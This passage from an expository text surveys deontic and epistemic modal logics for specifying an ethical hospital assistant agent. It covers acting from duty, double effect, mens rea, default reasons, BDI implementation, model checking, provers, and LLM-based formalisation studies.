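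Replacing "and" with "if ... then" does not help, because B_i O¬d → I_i ¬d is true of the thrifty assistant too. An inference rule does a little better, because a derivation that uses it can show how a duty leads to a goal. *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler, 2019) includes a rule under which an agent acquires the goal ψ if it believes φ and believes that it ought to ψ if φ. However, if the thrifty assistant's goal also follows from its wish to save money, there are two derivations of the goal, and the logic does not determine which explains the assistant's behaviour.

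### Making the intention depend on the duty

The following test builds on Cohen and Levesque's definition of a persistent goal relative to a background condition, which here is the duty. Similarly, in Castelfranchi's definition, x adopts another agent y's goal if x has that goal relative to the belief that y has it.

Since the record is already private, keeping it private cannot be a persistent goal. Let s be "the assistant has reached midnight without disclosing the record", which is false until midnight. The dutiful assistant then satisfies:

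G_i Later s ∧ B_i ¬s ∧ Before(B_i s ∨ B_i Never s ∨ B_i ¬Os, ¬G_i Later s)

It must keep the goal until it believes that it has succeeded, that it never will, or that it no longer has the duty.

This is too weak, because the assistant may still keep the goal after the duty ends. A thrifty assistant that would never give up before midnight also satisfies the formula. In fact, it would satisfy the formula with any other condition in place of Os, since adding an alternative to the list only makes the clause easier to meet. The test needs a further condition:

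Always(G_i Later s → B_i Os)

"Always" covers the present and all later times, so the condition requires that the assistant have the goal only while it believes in the duty. If the patient consents at noon, the thrifty assistant keeps its goal and fails the test. But if she doesn't consent that day, it believes in the duty until midnight and passes. Its motive in the morning would then depend on what the patient does at noon. To avoid this, the condition has to hold in every possible run of the same program, including those in which the patient consents.

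Even this version has counterexamples:

- A fearful assistant cares only about the points it loses for each violation. When it stops believing that it has a duty, it expects no penalty and drops the goal, so it passes. The designer can add the requirement that it keep the goal in runs where it believes nobody will find out. But an assistant that wants praise, or anything else that usually goes with doing one's duty, calls for another requirement.
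- An assistant with two motives wants to do its duty and to save money, and either motive would be enough by itself. It keeps the goal after the patient consents, so it fails, although before she consented it arguably was acting on its duty.
- An obedient assistant finds "O¬d" in a list of rules and acts on it, without any idea why a patient might want privacy. It passes the test.

Whether the obedient assistant is a counterexample depends on whether we want to define acting from duty or acting on a moral reason. Castelfranchi treats obedience without understanding as normal. A child brushes his teeth because his mother tells him to and knows nothing about decay, and citizens often obey laws whose purpose they don't understand. The obedient assistant may therefore act from duty. But the moral reason for keeping the record private is that the patient has not consented to its disclosure, and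 this assistant does not respond to that fact. To require that response, the designer can replace B_i Os in the test with the belief that the patient has not consented.

### Double effect

Some moral principles make an agent's attitudes part of the test for whether its action is permissible. One is the doctrine of double effect, which covers actions with both good and bad consequences. Govindarajulu and colleagues state a version with these clauses:

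1. When it acts, the agent believes that the action is not forbidden.
2. It believes that the net good of the action is greater than some positive amount γ.
3. It intends only the good effects and none of the bad ones.
4. It does not use the bad effects as a means to the good ones, unless it knows that they affect only itself.
5. If there are bad effects, it would rather be in a different situation, where it did not have to act.

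Suppose two assistants each send the insurer the insulin invoice, and both foresee that it will reveal the patient's diabetes. One only wants the insurer to pay. The other wants the insurer to infer the diagnosis so that it will offer the patient a place on a diabetes course. If the remaining clauses hold, sending the invoice is permissible for the first assistant but not for the second, even if their emails are identical, because the second intends the loss of privacy as a means of getting the patient that place.

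Clause 4 makes an exception for self-sacrifice, which the ordinary doctrine cannot account for. For example, an assistant under attack might erase its own memory so that the intruder cannot read it. The exception would rarely apply in a hospital, where losing the assistant's memory would probably harm patients too.

Govindarajulu and colleagues draw four requirements for a logic of ethics from clauses like these:

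- It needs several modalities, because ethical principles mention beliefs, intentions and obligations.
- Its modalities need times, because the agent's attitudes when it acts are the ones that matter. An assistant that starts hoping for the loss of privacy a week later has not changed what it did.
- It must express beliefs that an agent has about itself as itself, which philosophers call de se beliefs. An assistant might read that a command will erase unit 7 without realising that it is unit 7. It then knows that the harm falls on unit 7 but not that the harm falls on itself, so it cannot use the exception in clause 4.
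- It needs quantifiers, to compare an action with the alternatives and rank them by their consequences.

They leave counterfactuals off this list because only some theories may need them, although clause 5 already seems to need them. Their small calculus has quantifiers, times, and operators for belief, obligation and goals, but does not yet handle de se beliefs.

Clause 3 also requires a logic in which an agent can foresee an effect without intending it. Rao and Georgeff's logic allows this, but Cohen and Levesque's does not guarantee it. The first two clauses have a different weakness. They depend on what the agent believes, so an assistant can satisfy both if it wrongly believes that disclosing diagnoses is allowed and that disclosure does a great deal of good. Some philosophers reject the doctrine because they think bad intentions make the agent worse but do not make the action impermissible.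 Even a hospital that agreed would want to know the second assistant's intention, because it affects what that assistant will do next.

### Degrees of a guilty mind

Criminal law also takes account of attitudes, under the name mens rea, or guilty mind. Broersen (2009), in *Deontic Epistemic stit Logic Distinguishing Modes of 'Mens Rea'*, begins with five American categories, from most to least culpable: acting purposefully, knowingly, recklessly, negligently, and under strict liability, where the agent's state of mind is irrelevant. He defines different kinds of obligation by what counts as violating them. Let V be the sentence "there is a violation", and let □ mean "whatever happens from this moment on". In his logic an action takes effect at the next moment. An obligation to see to it that φ then has one of these forms:

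| Category | Definition of the obligation |
|---|---|
| Strict liability | □(¬[i stit φ] → [i stit V]) |
| Recklessly | □(¬K_i [i stit φ] → [i stit V]) |
| Between recklessly and knowingly | □(K_i ¬[i stit φ] → [i stit V]) |
| Knowingly | □(K_i [i stit ¬φ] → [i stit V]) |

Under the formula for strict liability, an agent commits a violation if it does not guarantee φ. If φ is "the record stays private", an assistant that leaves the record on a shared server is liable even if the insurer never looks there. Under the last formula, the assistant is liable only if it knowingly makes sure the record does not stay private.

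These formulas apply whether or not the agent knows about its obligation. For agents that know, Broersen writes K_i [i stit V] instead of [i stit V], so an agent that fails in its duty knows it is committing a violation.

The formula for recklessness covers too much. Compare four assistants, with φ as before:

| What the assistant does | ¬[i stit φ] | ¬K_i [i stit φ] | K_i ¬[i stit φ] | K_i [i stit ¬φ] | ¬B_i [i stit φ] |
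|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends the insurer a file it is sure is harmless, but somebody has mislabelled the record | true | true | false | false | false |
| Sends the record to an address it has not checked, which is the insurer's | true | true | false | false | true |
| Leaves the record on a server where it knows the insurer may look | true | true | true | false | true |
| Sends the record to an address it knows is the insurer's | true | true | true | true | true |

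The assistant with the mislabelled file made an honest mistake, and the one with the unchecked address was careless, but none of Broersen's four conditions distinguishes between them. Both meet his condition for recklessness, ¬K_i [i stit φ], and neither meets the intermediate condition. The last column replaces knowledge with belief, a change that is not in his paper, so that an agent is reckless if it does not believe that it is keeping the record private. Only the careless assistant meets this condition.

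Broersen's example of a train passenger has the same problem. The passenger infects the person next to him with a fatal disease that he does not know he has. Broersen denies that the passenger has committed a guilty act. Yet the passenger meets the condition for recklessness, because he does not knowingly keep his neighbour healthy.

Broersen uses the same formula for negligence as for strict liability, since what the agent actually knew doesn't matter in either case. But negligence also depends on what a reasonable person would have known, which requires a standard from outside the logic. Lawyers also disagree about negligence. In the conference volume edited by Liu and colleagues, Marcia Baron reports that everyone accepts recklessness as sufficient for criminal liability, but that people dispute whether negligence is sufficient, partly because they disagree about which examples are negligent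 and which are reckless.

He leaves acting purposefully to future work because his logic has no goals or intentions. Adding I_i ¬φ to the condition for acting knowingly would not be enough, because an agent can act purposefully without knowing that it will succeed. For example, an assistant might leave the record on the shared server in the hope that the insurer will find it, without knowing that the insurer will look.

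### Reasons that lose

All these definitions use O for a final verdict. Another tradition starts from reasons, which can count for or against an action without settling the matter. Stronger opposing reasons can outweigh them, and further facts can undercut them so that they no longer count at all.

Suppose paramedics ask about a patient's medication. She has not consented to sharing this information, which is a reason to refuse, but she is unconscious and in danger, which is a stronger reason to answer. Her lack of consent is outweighed but still counts, so the hospital should perhaps explain to her afterwards what it did. In a different case, the assistant has her signed consent to send data to the insurer, but learns that she was sedated when she signed. Her signature is now no reason to send the data, and nobody has to apologise for ignoring it.

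John Horty, in his book *Reasons as Defaults* (2012), represents a reason as the premise of a default rule and gives some rules priority over others. Two rules cover the paramedics:

- r1: if the patient has not consented, do not tell the paramedics.
- r2: if there is an emergency, tell the paramedics.

Rule r2 has priority. A scenario is a set of rules that the assistant might act on. In a given scenario, a rule is binding if it meets three conditions:

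1. Its premise follows from the facts and the conclusions of the rules in the scenario.
2. The facts and those conclusions do not contradict its own conclusion.
3. No rule with higher priority both applies and has a contrary conclusion.

In simple cases like this one, a scenario is proper if it contains exactly the rules that are binding in it. The facts are that there is an emergency and the patient has not consented:

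| Rules in the scenario | Rules binding in it | Proper? |
|---|---|---|
| None | r2 | No |
| r1 | None | No |
| r2 | r2 | Yes |
| r1 and r2 | None | No |

In the scenario with only r1, r1 fails condition 3, because r2 applies and has priority. Rule r2 fails condition 2, because the scenario already contains the conclusion not to tell. The only proper scenario contains r2 alone, so the assistant ought to tell the paramedics.

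If neither rule had priority, there would be two proper scenarios, one for each rule. The agent in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025), which uses a version of Horty's theory, chooses between such scenarios at random. This is reasonable if the reasons are equal, but if the designer merely forgot to rank them, the assistant would still choose at random, even in an emergency.

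Horty handles undercutting by naming the rules, so that one rule can take another out of consideration. The rule "if the patient was sedated, disregard her signature" removes the reason to send the data to the insurer, but does not by itself supply a reason against sending it.

This approach offers another account of acting for a reason, in which the assistant acts on the premises of the rules that produced its decision. If two rules in the proper scenario both support keeping the secret, the assistant acts on both reasons, so the case of the assistant with two motives is no longer a problem. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024) claims that an agent that acts on such a theory has good reasons for its moral decisions. But in the paper's design, the theory is a filter on a learning agent, which may choose only among the actions the theory permits. The system as a whole represents its reasons,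 but if only the learning component counts as the agent, it may merely comply, like the filtered assistant. The project also aims to have the agent learn the rules and their priorities.

### Whether deontic logic can keep the reasons

In standard deontic logic, if t is "the assistant tells the paramedics", weighing the emergency against the patient's privacy results in Ot (t is obligatory). The same formula would be true if the patient had consented and there had been nothing to weigh. The designer also can't write both rules as axioms, because the logic is monotonic (extra premises never remove a conclusion) and an emergency without consent would yield both Ot and O¬t. Restricting the privacy rule to non-emergencies gives the correct verdict, but the patient's lack of consent then no longer appears as a reason in an emergency.

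A defender of conditional obligation over ranked worlds has a good reply to part of this. Both of these formulas can be true:

- O(¬t / no consent)
- O(t / no consent and emergency)

The new information changes the verdict without a contradiction. The signed consent form produces the same pattern. Given her signature, the assistant ought to send the data, but given her signature and the sedation, it ought not to. So these pairs of formulas do not capture the difference between her lack of consent, which was outweighed, and her signature, which was undercut.

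The ranking of worlds may still reflect the difference in other conditional obligations. If lack of consent still counts in an emergency, then in the best worlds without consent the assistant tells the paramedics only what they need to know, but with consent it could send the whole record. A designer can therefore recover some of the reasons by comparing many conditional obligations, while default rules state them directly.

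Piazza and Sabatini also keep the reasons visible, but in a non-modal system where each step of a derivation carries a list of what must and must not be provable for its rules to apply. One example is the rule that a man who prays ought to wear tefillin (small leather boxes containing scripture) unless it is night. A derivation of this duty records that it depends on his praying, his being male, and the absence of a proof that it is night. This record shows what would cancel the duty, but not whether the exception outweighs the original reason or undercuts it.

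A designer can also combine the two approaches by using default rules to weigh reasons and treating Oφ as true if φ follows in every proper scenario. O can then still appear in formulas about what the assistant believes and what others ought to know, while the default rules explain why Oφ holds. However, a default rule is not a formula, so it cannot appear after B_i unless the designer gives rules names. Wiegel preferred modal to defeasible logic mainly for practical reasons, including its better decision procedures, its fit with BDI and his limited time, and he stresses that he was not rejecting defeasible logic.

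### Thin and thick concepts

Wiegel also observes that specifying moral agents in logic favours what Bernard Williams called thin moral concepts over thick ones. "Good" is thin because it leaves open what makes something good, while "loyal" is thicker because it has more definite content. The obligation operator O is as thin as a moral concept can be, since it can precede any sentence. Wiegel thinks modal logic can "probably" express loyalty too, but he concentrates on the thin concepts he thinks a designer needs first.

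Loyalty would be difficult to define because it depends on the agent's reasons. The thrifty assistant and the fearful one both keep the patient's secret, but neither is loyal to her. A designer might call an assistant loyal to a patient if it adopts her goals, in Castelfranchi's sense, and keeps them when somebody else offers it something better. By that definition, an assistant that helps her defraud the insurer is loyal. Some people would accept this and say that loyalty can be misplaced, while others would call the assistant servile.

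## Proving, testing and building from a specification

Wiegel specified moral agents in modal logic and then programmed them. In 2007 he judged that combined modal logics are "excellent for modelling required moral behaviour, and of little use in implementing" it. This fits Halpern's view that logic helps the designers of robots more than the robots themselves. But a hospital with twenty good formulas still has to build a working assistant from them and check whether it does what they require.

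### Translating the rules by hand

A programmer can also translate the formulas by hand instead of running them directly or compiling them. Wiegel did so in JACK, an extension of Java for BDI agents that does not accept modal formulas. He knew of no compiler for modal logic, and he doubted that automation was feasible given the worst-case complexity of modal reasoning.

Wiegel and van den Berg translate the hospital case into JACK's belief sets and plans. A belief set is a table of facts, and a plan is a procedure for responding to an event. In outline, the duty to inform the doctor then works like this:

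1. The laboratory's message adds a row to a belief set, for instance "patient 12, potassium, 6.1".
2. The new row triggers an event.
3. The assistant finds a plan that responds to this kind of event.
4. Before the plan runs, the assistant checks the plan's conditions against its belief sets, which also record what it ought to do or may do.
5. If the plan passes the check, the assistant sends the result to the doctor.

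This translation preserves some operators better than others. B_i φ becomes a row in a table, and I_i φ becomes a plan that the assistant has adopted. O becomes only a label. JACK does not apply axiom D to it, so a table can contain both a duty to send a message and a duty not to send it, unless the programmer writes code that detects the conflict. K_g φ has no direct counterpart, because the assistant's tables do not contain the doctor's knowledge. The programmer has to use a weaker substitute that the assistant can record, such as an acknowledgement.

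Prohibitions cause a different problem, because a programmer can write a plan for sending a record, but it is unclear what a plan for not disclosing one would be. Wiegel tried to build agents that obey commands of the form "thou shall not" and concluded that such commands refer to classes of actions with a common effect. The privacy rule, for example, covers disclosure by email, invoice or shared folder. The check in step 4 therefore has to compare each plan's effects with the forbidden one, and somebody has to list those effects beforehand. If nobody has recorded that the insulin invoice reveals diabetes, the check will let it through.

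Wiegel builds agents partly to make discoveries like this one. He also programmed the economist John Harsanyi's version of utilitarianism and found that it was underspecified as Harsanyi presented it. A programmer who translates a specification by hand will find similar gaps, though she may fill them without telling the designer.

### What the tables leave out

The check before a plan runs depends on how the program treats missing entries. In a closed-world belief set, whatever is missing is false. In an open-world belief set, it is unknown. The designer also has to decide whether to list obligations (including obligations not to do something) or permissions. Suppose a physiotherapist asks for the patient's blood results, and no entry mentions physiotherapists:

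| The designer lists | Closed world | Open world |
|---|---|---|
| Obligations | The assistant may send the results | Unknown |
| Permissions | The assistant must not send them | Unknown |

The closed-world conclusions follow from the definition of P as "not O not". If a closed list of obligations contains no duty to withhold the results, there is no such duty, so sending them is permitted. If a closed list of permissions does not include sending them, that is not permitted, so the assistant ought not to do it.

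A closed list of permissions is therefore stricter than a closed list of obligations. (Wiegel and van den Berg's conclusion contradicts their analysis on this point.) With an open list, the designer needs a further rule for unknown cases. If the assistant refuses all of them, an open list of permissions is as strict as a closed one. If it asks a member of staff, the hospital may get better decisions, but only if somebody answers in time.

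Neither closed list behaves like KD. Axiom D implies that for any φ, either φ or ¬φ is permitted. An empty closed list of permissions permits neither sending the results nor not sending them, so the assistant ought to do both, which is impossible. A program avoids this contradiction if it checks only its plans, since doing nothing is not a plan. But then doing nothing is always allowed, even when the doctor urgently needs a result, so the duty to inform her has to be recorded separately.

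A closed list of obligations has the opposite fault of permitting too much. If the list forbids sending the insurer the diagnosis, it follows in KD that the assistant must not send the diagnosis together with the patient's address. A program that only looks for an entry about this combination finds none and permits it. Looking up an entry takes much less computation than proving a theorem, but it misses the consequences that made the logic useful.

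### Model checking

Since a hand translation can go wrong, the hospital needs a way to compare the program with the specification. Lomuscio and Sergot's deontic interpreted systems provide one. They take an interpreted system and divide each component's local states into correct and incorrect ones. Obligation then has this definition:

O_i φ is true at a global state if and only if φ is true at every possible global state in which i's local state is correct.

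O_i φ therefore means that φ is true whenever i is working correctly. Take the assistant and the doctor's terminal again, with the automatic reply that can acknowledge a message the terminal never received. If p is "the result has reached the terminal", the global states are:

| Global state | Assistant | Terminal | Is the terminal's state correct? | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g1 | not sent | empty | yes | false |
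| g2 | sent | empty | yes | false |
| g3 | sent | result received | yes | true |
| g4 | acknowledged | result received | yes | true |
| g5 | acknowledged | false acknowledgement sent | no | false |

The terminal ought to be such that if the assistant has an acknowledgement, the result has arrived. This obligation holds because the only exception is g5, where the terminal's state is incorrect. Because of g5, the assistant does not know p at g4. If we assume that the terminal is working correctly, we can ignore g5, and the assistant then knows p. Lomuscio and Sergot's operator for knowledge under such an assumption helps a hospital decide how far its programs may trust each other.

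A model checker, such as MCMAS, automates these calculations. The designer describes the components, their possible actions and their incorrect states, and the checker determines whether a formula is true. It covers every run of the model, including runs a tester would not have thought of. If the formula is false, the checker can often produce a run in which it fails. The main difficulties are the number of states and the work of keeping the model accurate. If a programmer changes a JACK plan and nobody updates the model, the old result no longer applies to the program.

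The definition of O_i also limits which duties the designer can express. It does not refer to the current state, so O_i φ is true either at every state or at none. A duty that begins only after a disclosure, such as a duty to send a breach notice, therefore cannot have the form O_i φ. If the designer counts every state after a disclosure as incorrect, O_i does not take any of those states into account, including the ones where the assistant sends a notice. Contrary-to-duty obligations therefore need a different operator.

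### A prover for belief and obligation

Model checking requires a description of all the states, whereas a theorem prover works from the formulas and can reason about every patient at once. Govindarajulu and colleagues wrote a prover for their small calculus of belief, obligation and goals. They also want such a program to handle simple arithmetic and causation, explain its conclusions, and find the most ethical action in a situation instead of only assessing a proposed action.

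They wanted to take advantage of progress in first-order provers, but rejected two direct ways of doing so. Treating modal operators as ordinary predicates is fast but can lead to contradictions. Encoding the whole modal proof system in first-order logic is accurate but can be slow. Their own method, shadowing, replaces each modal formula with a single letter before calling the first-order prover. Suppose the premises are:

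1. The assistant believes that the potassium is high.
2. The assistant believes that it ought to inform the doctor if the potassium is high.
3. If the assistant has the goal of informing the doctor, there is a message in the queue.

We want to prove that there is a message in the queue. After shadowing, line 1 is A, line 2 is B, and line 3 is "if C, there is a message in the queue". The first-order prover cannot finish the proof because nothing implies C. The program then returns to the original formulas and applies its modal rules, one of which derives the goal of informing the doctor from lines 1 and 2. In the next round, shadowing turns this goal into C, and the first-order prover completes the proof.

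Shadowing also solves the substitution problem. The letter for "the assistant believes that it is writing to the patient's doctor" contains no names, so the prover cannot replace "the patient's doctor" with "the insurer's adviser", even with the premise that Dr Visser is both.

There is not yet enough evidence for a hospital to rely on the method. Govindarajulu and colleagues leave benchmarks and the proof that the algorithm is sound and complete for future work. Their sketch assumes a first-order prover that reports failure whenever no proof exists. Church and Turing showed that no such prover is possible, so a real program needs a time limit, and running out of time does not show that an action is safe.

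Their rule for belief also lets every belief persist. If the assistant believes at noon that the patient consents, and at one o'clock that she does not, the rule combines the two into a belief in a contradiction. The designer can prevent this by including the time in the content of each belief, so that the assistant believes the patient consented at noon and did not consent at one.

### Modal logic inside higher-order logic

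That prover handles one calculus. In 2020, Christoph Benzmüller, Xavier Parent and Leendert van der Torre presented LogiKEy, a method for using the same software with many logics. It defines each logic inside classical higher-order logic, where variables can range over properties and functions as well as objects. *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (Farjami, Redondi and Valentino, 2026) gives the definitions for KD in about twenty lines. A formula is a property of worlds, so "the doctor has the result" is the property of being a world where she has it. The connectives, O and axiom D then work as they do in a Kripke model.

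The definitions use the same quantifiers over worlds as the standard translation, but the designer doesn't have to translate each formula. In higher-order logic, O can be a function that takes a formula as its argument, so the designer defines it once and then writes Op as usual.

The designer can then use the proof assistant Isabelle with its tools Sledgehammer, which looks for proofs, and Nitpick, which looks for small models, including countermodels. With the hospital's version of Chisholm's premises in KD, Isabelle could prove a contradiction before anybody had written any code. The designer could then load different definitions to switch to conditional obligation over ranked worlds, and Nitpick could confirm that the premises now have a model.

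This flexibility makes getting an answer less certain. A program written only for KD can decide every KD formula, given enough time. Higher-order logic is undecidable, so Isabelle's automatic tools may fail on a formula that the specialised program would decide.

The printed definitions also make it easy to misstate a violation, because they let a designer assert a formula only by saying that it is true at every world. If she enters "the assistant discloses the record" this way, the assistant also discloses it at all the ideal worlds, so the disclosure becomes obligatory and contradicts the privacy rule. To describe a violation, she has to name the actual world and assert the disclosure only there.

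### Language models as translators

Somebody still has to write the formulas. Farjami and colleagues used language models to write them and tested how the choice of logic affects the results. Each of their 103 cases contains premises, a hypothesis and an explanation of why the hypothesis follows. In one case, a severely confused patient with a high fever refuses a simple treatment that would save his life, and the hypothesis is that you ought to treat him. According to the explanation, his refusal would normally be a reason not to treat him, but his confusion undercuts that reason, so only the reason to treat him remains.

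The experiment has four stages:

1. A language model translates the premises, the explanation and the hypothesis into formulas.
2. Isabelle checks that the formulas are grammatical and that the premises and explanation do not contradict each other.
3. Isabelle tries to prove the hypothesis.
4. If it fails, the language model sees which step failed and rewrites the explanation. This can happen up to three times.

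The models were GPT-4o and the first version of DeepSeek. Each worked with first-order logic, KD and two logics of conditional obligation, one based on ranked worlds and the other by Carmo and Jones. In first-order logic, principles such as "whatever is obligatory is permitted" had to be added as extra axioms. The overall results, with DeepSeek first and GPT-4o second, were:

| Logic | Hypotheses proved | Syntax errors | Average time per success |
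|---|---|---|---|
| First-order logic | 42.72%, 39.81% | 3.9%, 2.9% | 109 s, 104 s |
| KD | 76.70%, 77.67% | 7.8%, 1.9% | 65 s, 59 s |
| Ranked worlds | 60.19%, 51.46% | 16.5%, 12.6% | 69 s, 65 s |
| Carmo and Jones | 61.17%, 74.76% | 19.4%, 5.8% | 60 s, 50 s |

(The paper prints "6019.0" for ranked worlds with DeepSeek, but its results by domain add up to 62 cases, or 60.19%.) KD also needed the fewest rewrites per success, averaging 0.43 and 0.60, against 0.91 and 0.83 for first-order logic. Farjami and colleagues describe first-order logic as more robust against syntax errors, which is true for DeepSeek, but GPT-4o made the fewest errors in KD.

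The overall rates conceal large differences between domains. Converted into numbers of cases, again with DeepSeek first, the results were:

| Domain | Cases | First-order logic | KD | Ranked worlds | Carmo and Jones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical logic | 5 | 5, 4 | 5, 4 | 5, 4 | 4, 3 |
| Common sense | 10 | 9, 8 | 7, 5 | 7, 6 | 4, 5 |
| Default reasoning | 17 | 9, 12 | 14, 13 | 10, 11 | 9, 15 |
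| Modalities | 24 | 14, 11 | 21, 22 | 15, 14 | 15, 15 |
| Bioethics | 47 | 7, 6 | 32, 36 | 25, 18 | 31, 39 |

Most of KD's advantage comes from the last two domains, modalities and bioethics. In the other 32 cases, KD proved 26 hypotheses to first-order logic's 23 with DeepSeek, and 22 to its 24 with GPT-4o. The modalities result is not very surprising, since many of those cases depend on relations between obligation, permission and prohibition that are built into KD. The bioethics result is more interesting. With GPT-4o, KD proved 36 of the 47 hypotheses and first-order logic proved 6, a gap too large to dismiss as chance.

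But the formulas in the two logics differed in their level of detail as well as in the operator O. The prompt for KD required the model to represent each action by a single letter, so "the doctor treats the patient" could be p. The prompt for first-order logic required an event of treating, with the doctor and the patient in separate roles. A proof can fail in more places when the formulas are more detailed, for instance if one sentence mentions a treatment and the next mentions treating. We therefore cannot tell how much of the gap is due to O and how much to the simpler formulas. A fairer test would use the same level of detail in both logics.

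The success rate also measures only whether Isabelle found a proof. The language model can add any statement to the explanation, provided the result is consistent. In the fever case, GPT-4o's first revision in KD added that when the benefit is the primary consideration and the reason against treatment is undercut, you ought to treat. This comes close to assuming the hypothesis, yet the revisions in KD never led to a valid explanation.

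The proof succeeded only in Carmo and Jones's logic, which represented both reasons as conditional obligations. In the revised explanation, the obligation to provide treatment "takes precedence" when a refusal is not autonomous. But in the original explanation the refusal was undercut, not outweighed, so the proof succeeded after the model had changed the argument. A logic can also score well on this measure because it proves too much, as some versions of Carmo and Jones's logic do.

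Both models are old by the standards of late 2026. Newer ones might make fewer syntax errors or handle the event formulas better, and the ranking of the logics could change too. *Intermediate Languages Matter* (2025) compared several non-modal languages and found that the best one depended on the model. By one measure, first-order logic came first in three of eight set-ups, answer set programming (a rule language) in three, and the notation of a language-processing toolkit in two.

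The cases also leave out much of what a moral agent needs. There are 103 in total, so some domains contain very few, and no domain is devoted to contrary-to-duty obligations, where KD does worst. The experiment used modal operators only for obligation, permission and prohibition, so it does not show how well a language model would formalise a rule that also mentions belief and knowledge.

### A university's rule book

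Kaewsawee, Silpasuwanchai and Anutariya (2026), in *PolicyKG*, worked with real rules instead of constructed cases. Their system, published in August, uses Mistral 7B, a small open language model, to turn the policies of the Asian Institute of Technology into automatic checks. Five documents with 1,663 sentences yielded 443 rules. The model classified each rule as an obligation, a permission or a prohibition and then wrote a formula for it. For the rule that all students must pay tuition fees before each semester, the formula is:

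∀x(Student(x) → O payFee(x))

A fixed procedure then converts the formula into a constraint on the university's data. An obligation requires at least one entry of the relevant kind, so a student with no recorded payment is reported as violating it. A prohibition allows no such entry, and a permission produces only an informational note.

The model produced well-formed formulas for 351 of the 443 rules, or 79.2%. Most of the 92 failures involved long or compound sentences, bulleted lists or formatting problems. A well-formed formula can still be wrong. For example, the formula about tuition fees omits "before each semester", so a student who pays a year late would satisfy it. The model also misclassified 13.1% of the rules, and mistook 22 of the 75 permissions for obligations.

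The model did much worse on 200 clauses from leases, which often express permission with the phrase "shall be entitled to". It tended to treat "shall" as a sign of obligation, and scored 0.038 on a scale from 0 to 1 for recognising permissions. If a hospital policy said that a patient shall be entitled to withhold her record from the insurer, the same mistake would produce a formula that requires her to withhold it.

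Kaewsawee and colleagues also looked for rules that need more than first-order quantifiers, such as those that generalise over properties or other rules. An automatic search of all 443 rules found none, and neither did one author's review of the 92 failures. If this audit missed nothing, the true rate of such rules is below 0.67%, with 95% confidence. This is encouraging for designers of office rules, but the hospital's principle that the assistant should keep every promise does generalise in this way. One university's policies cannot show how common such generalisation is among moral rules.

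The study did not compare first-order logic with modal logic, so this finding does not favour either. The study's language combines quantifiers and predicates from first-order logic with the operators O, P and F from modal logic, along with the modal principle that whatever is obligatory is permitted. It also quantifies into obligation, since a quantifier outside O binds the x in payFee(x), although the paper's own definition allows O only before formulas without such variables. Comparing the two approaches would require formalising the same rules once with O and once with explicit worlds, and counting the errors in each.

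The system gives some support to Wiegel's verdict. Modal formulas help people review what a rule requires, but the program that checks student records makes no inferences with O, which has by then been translated into a label and a minimum number of entries. If one rule required an entry and another prohibited it, the formulas would be inconsistent under axiom D, but the data checker would only report a violation for every student.

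The format also allows only one deontic operator per rule and has no operators for belief or knowledge, so it can express a university's demand for tuition fees but not the hospital's demand that the assistant make sure the doctor knows what the assistant believes about her patient.
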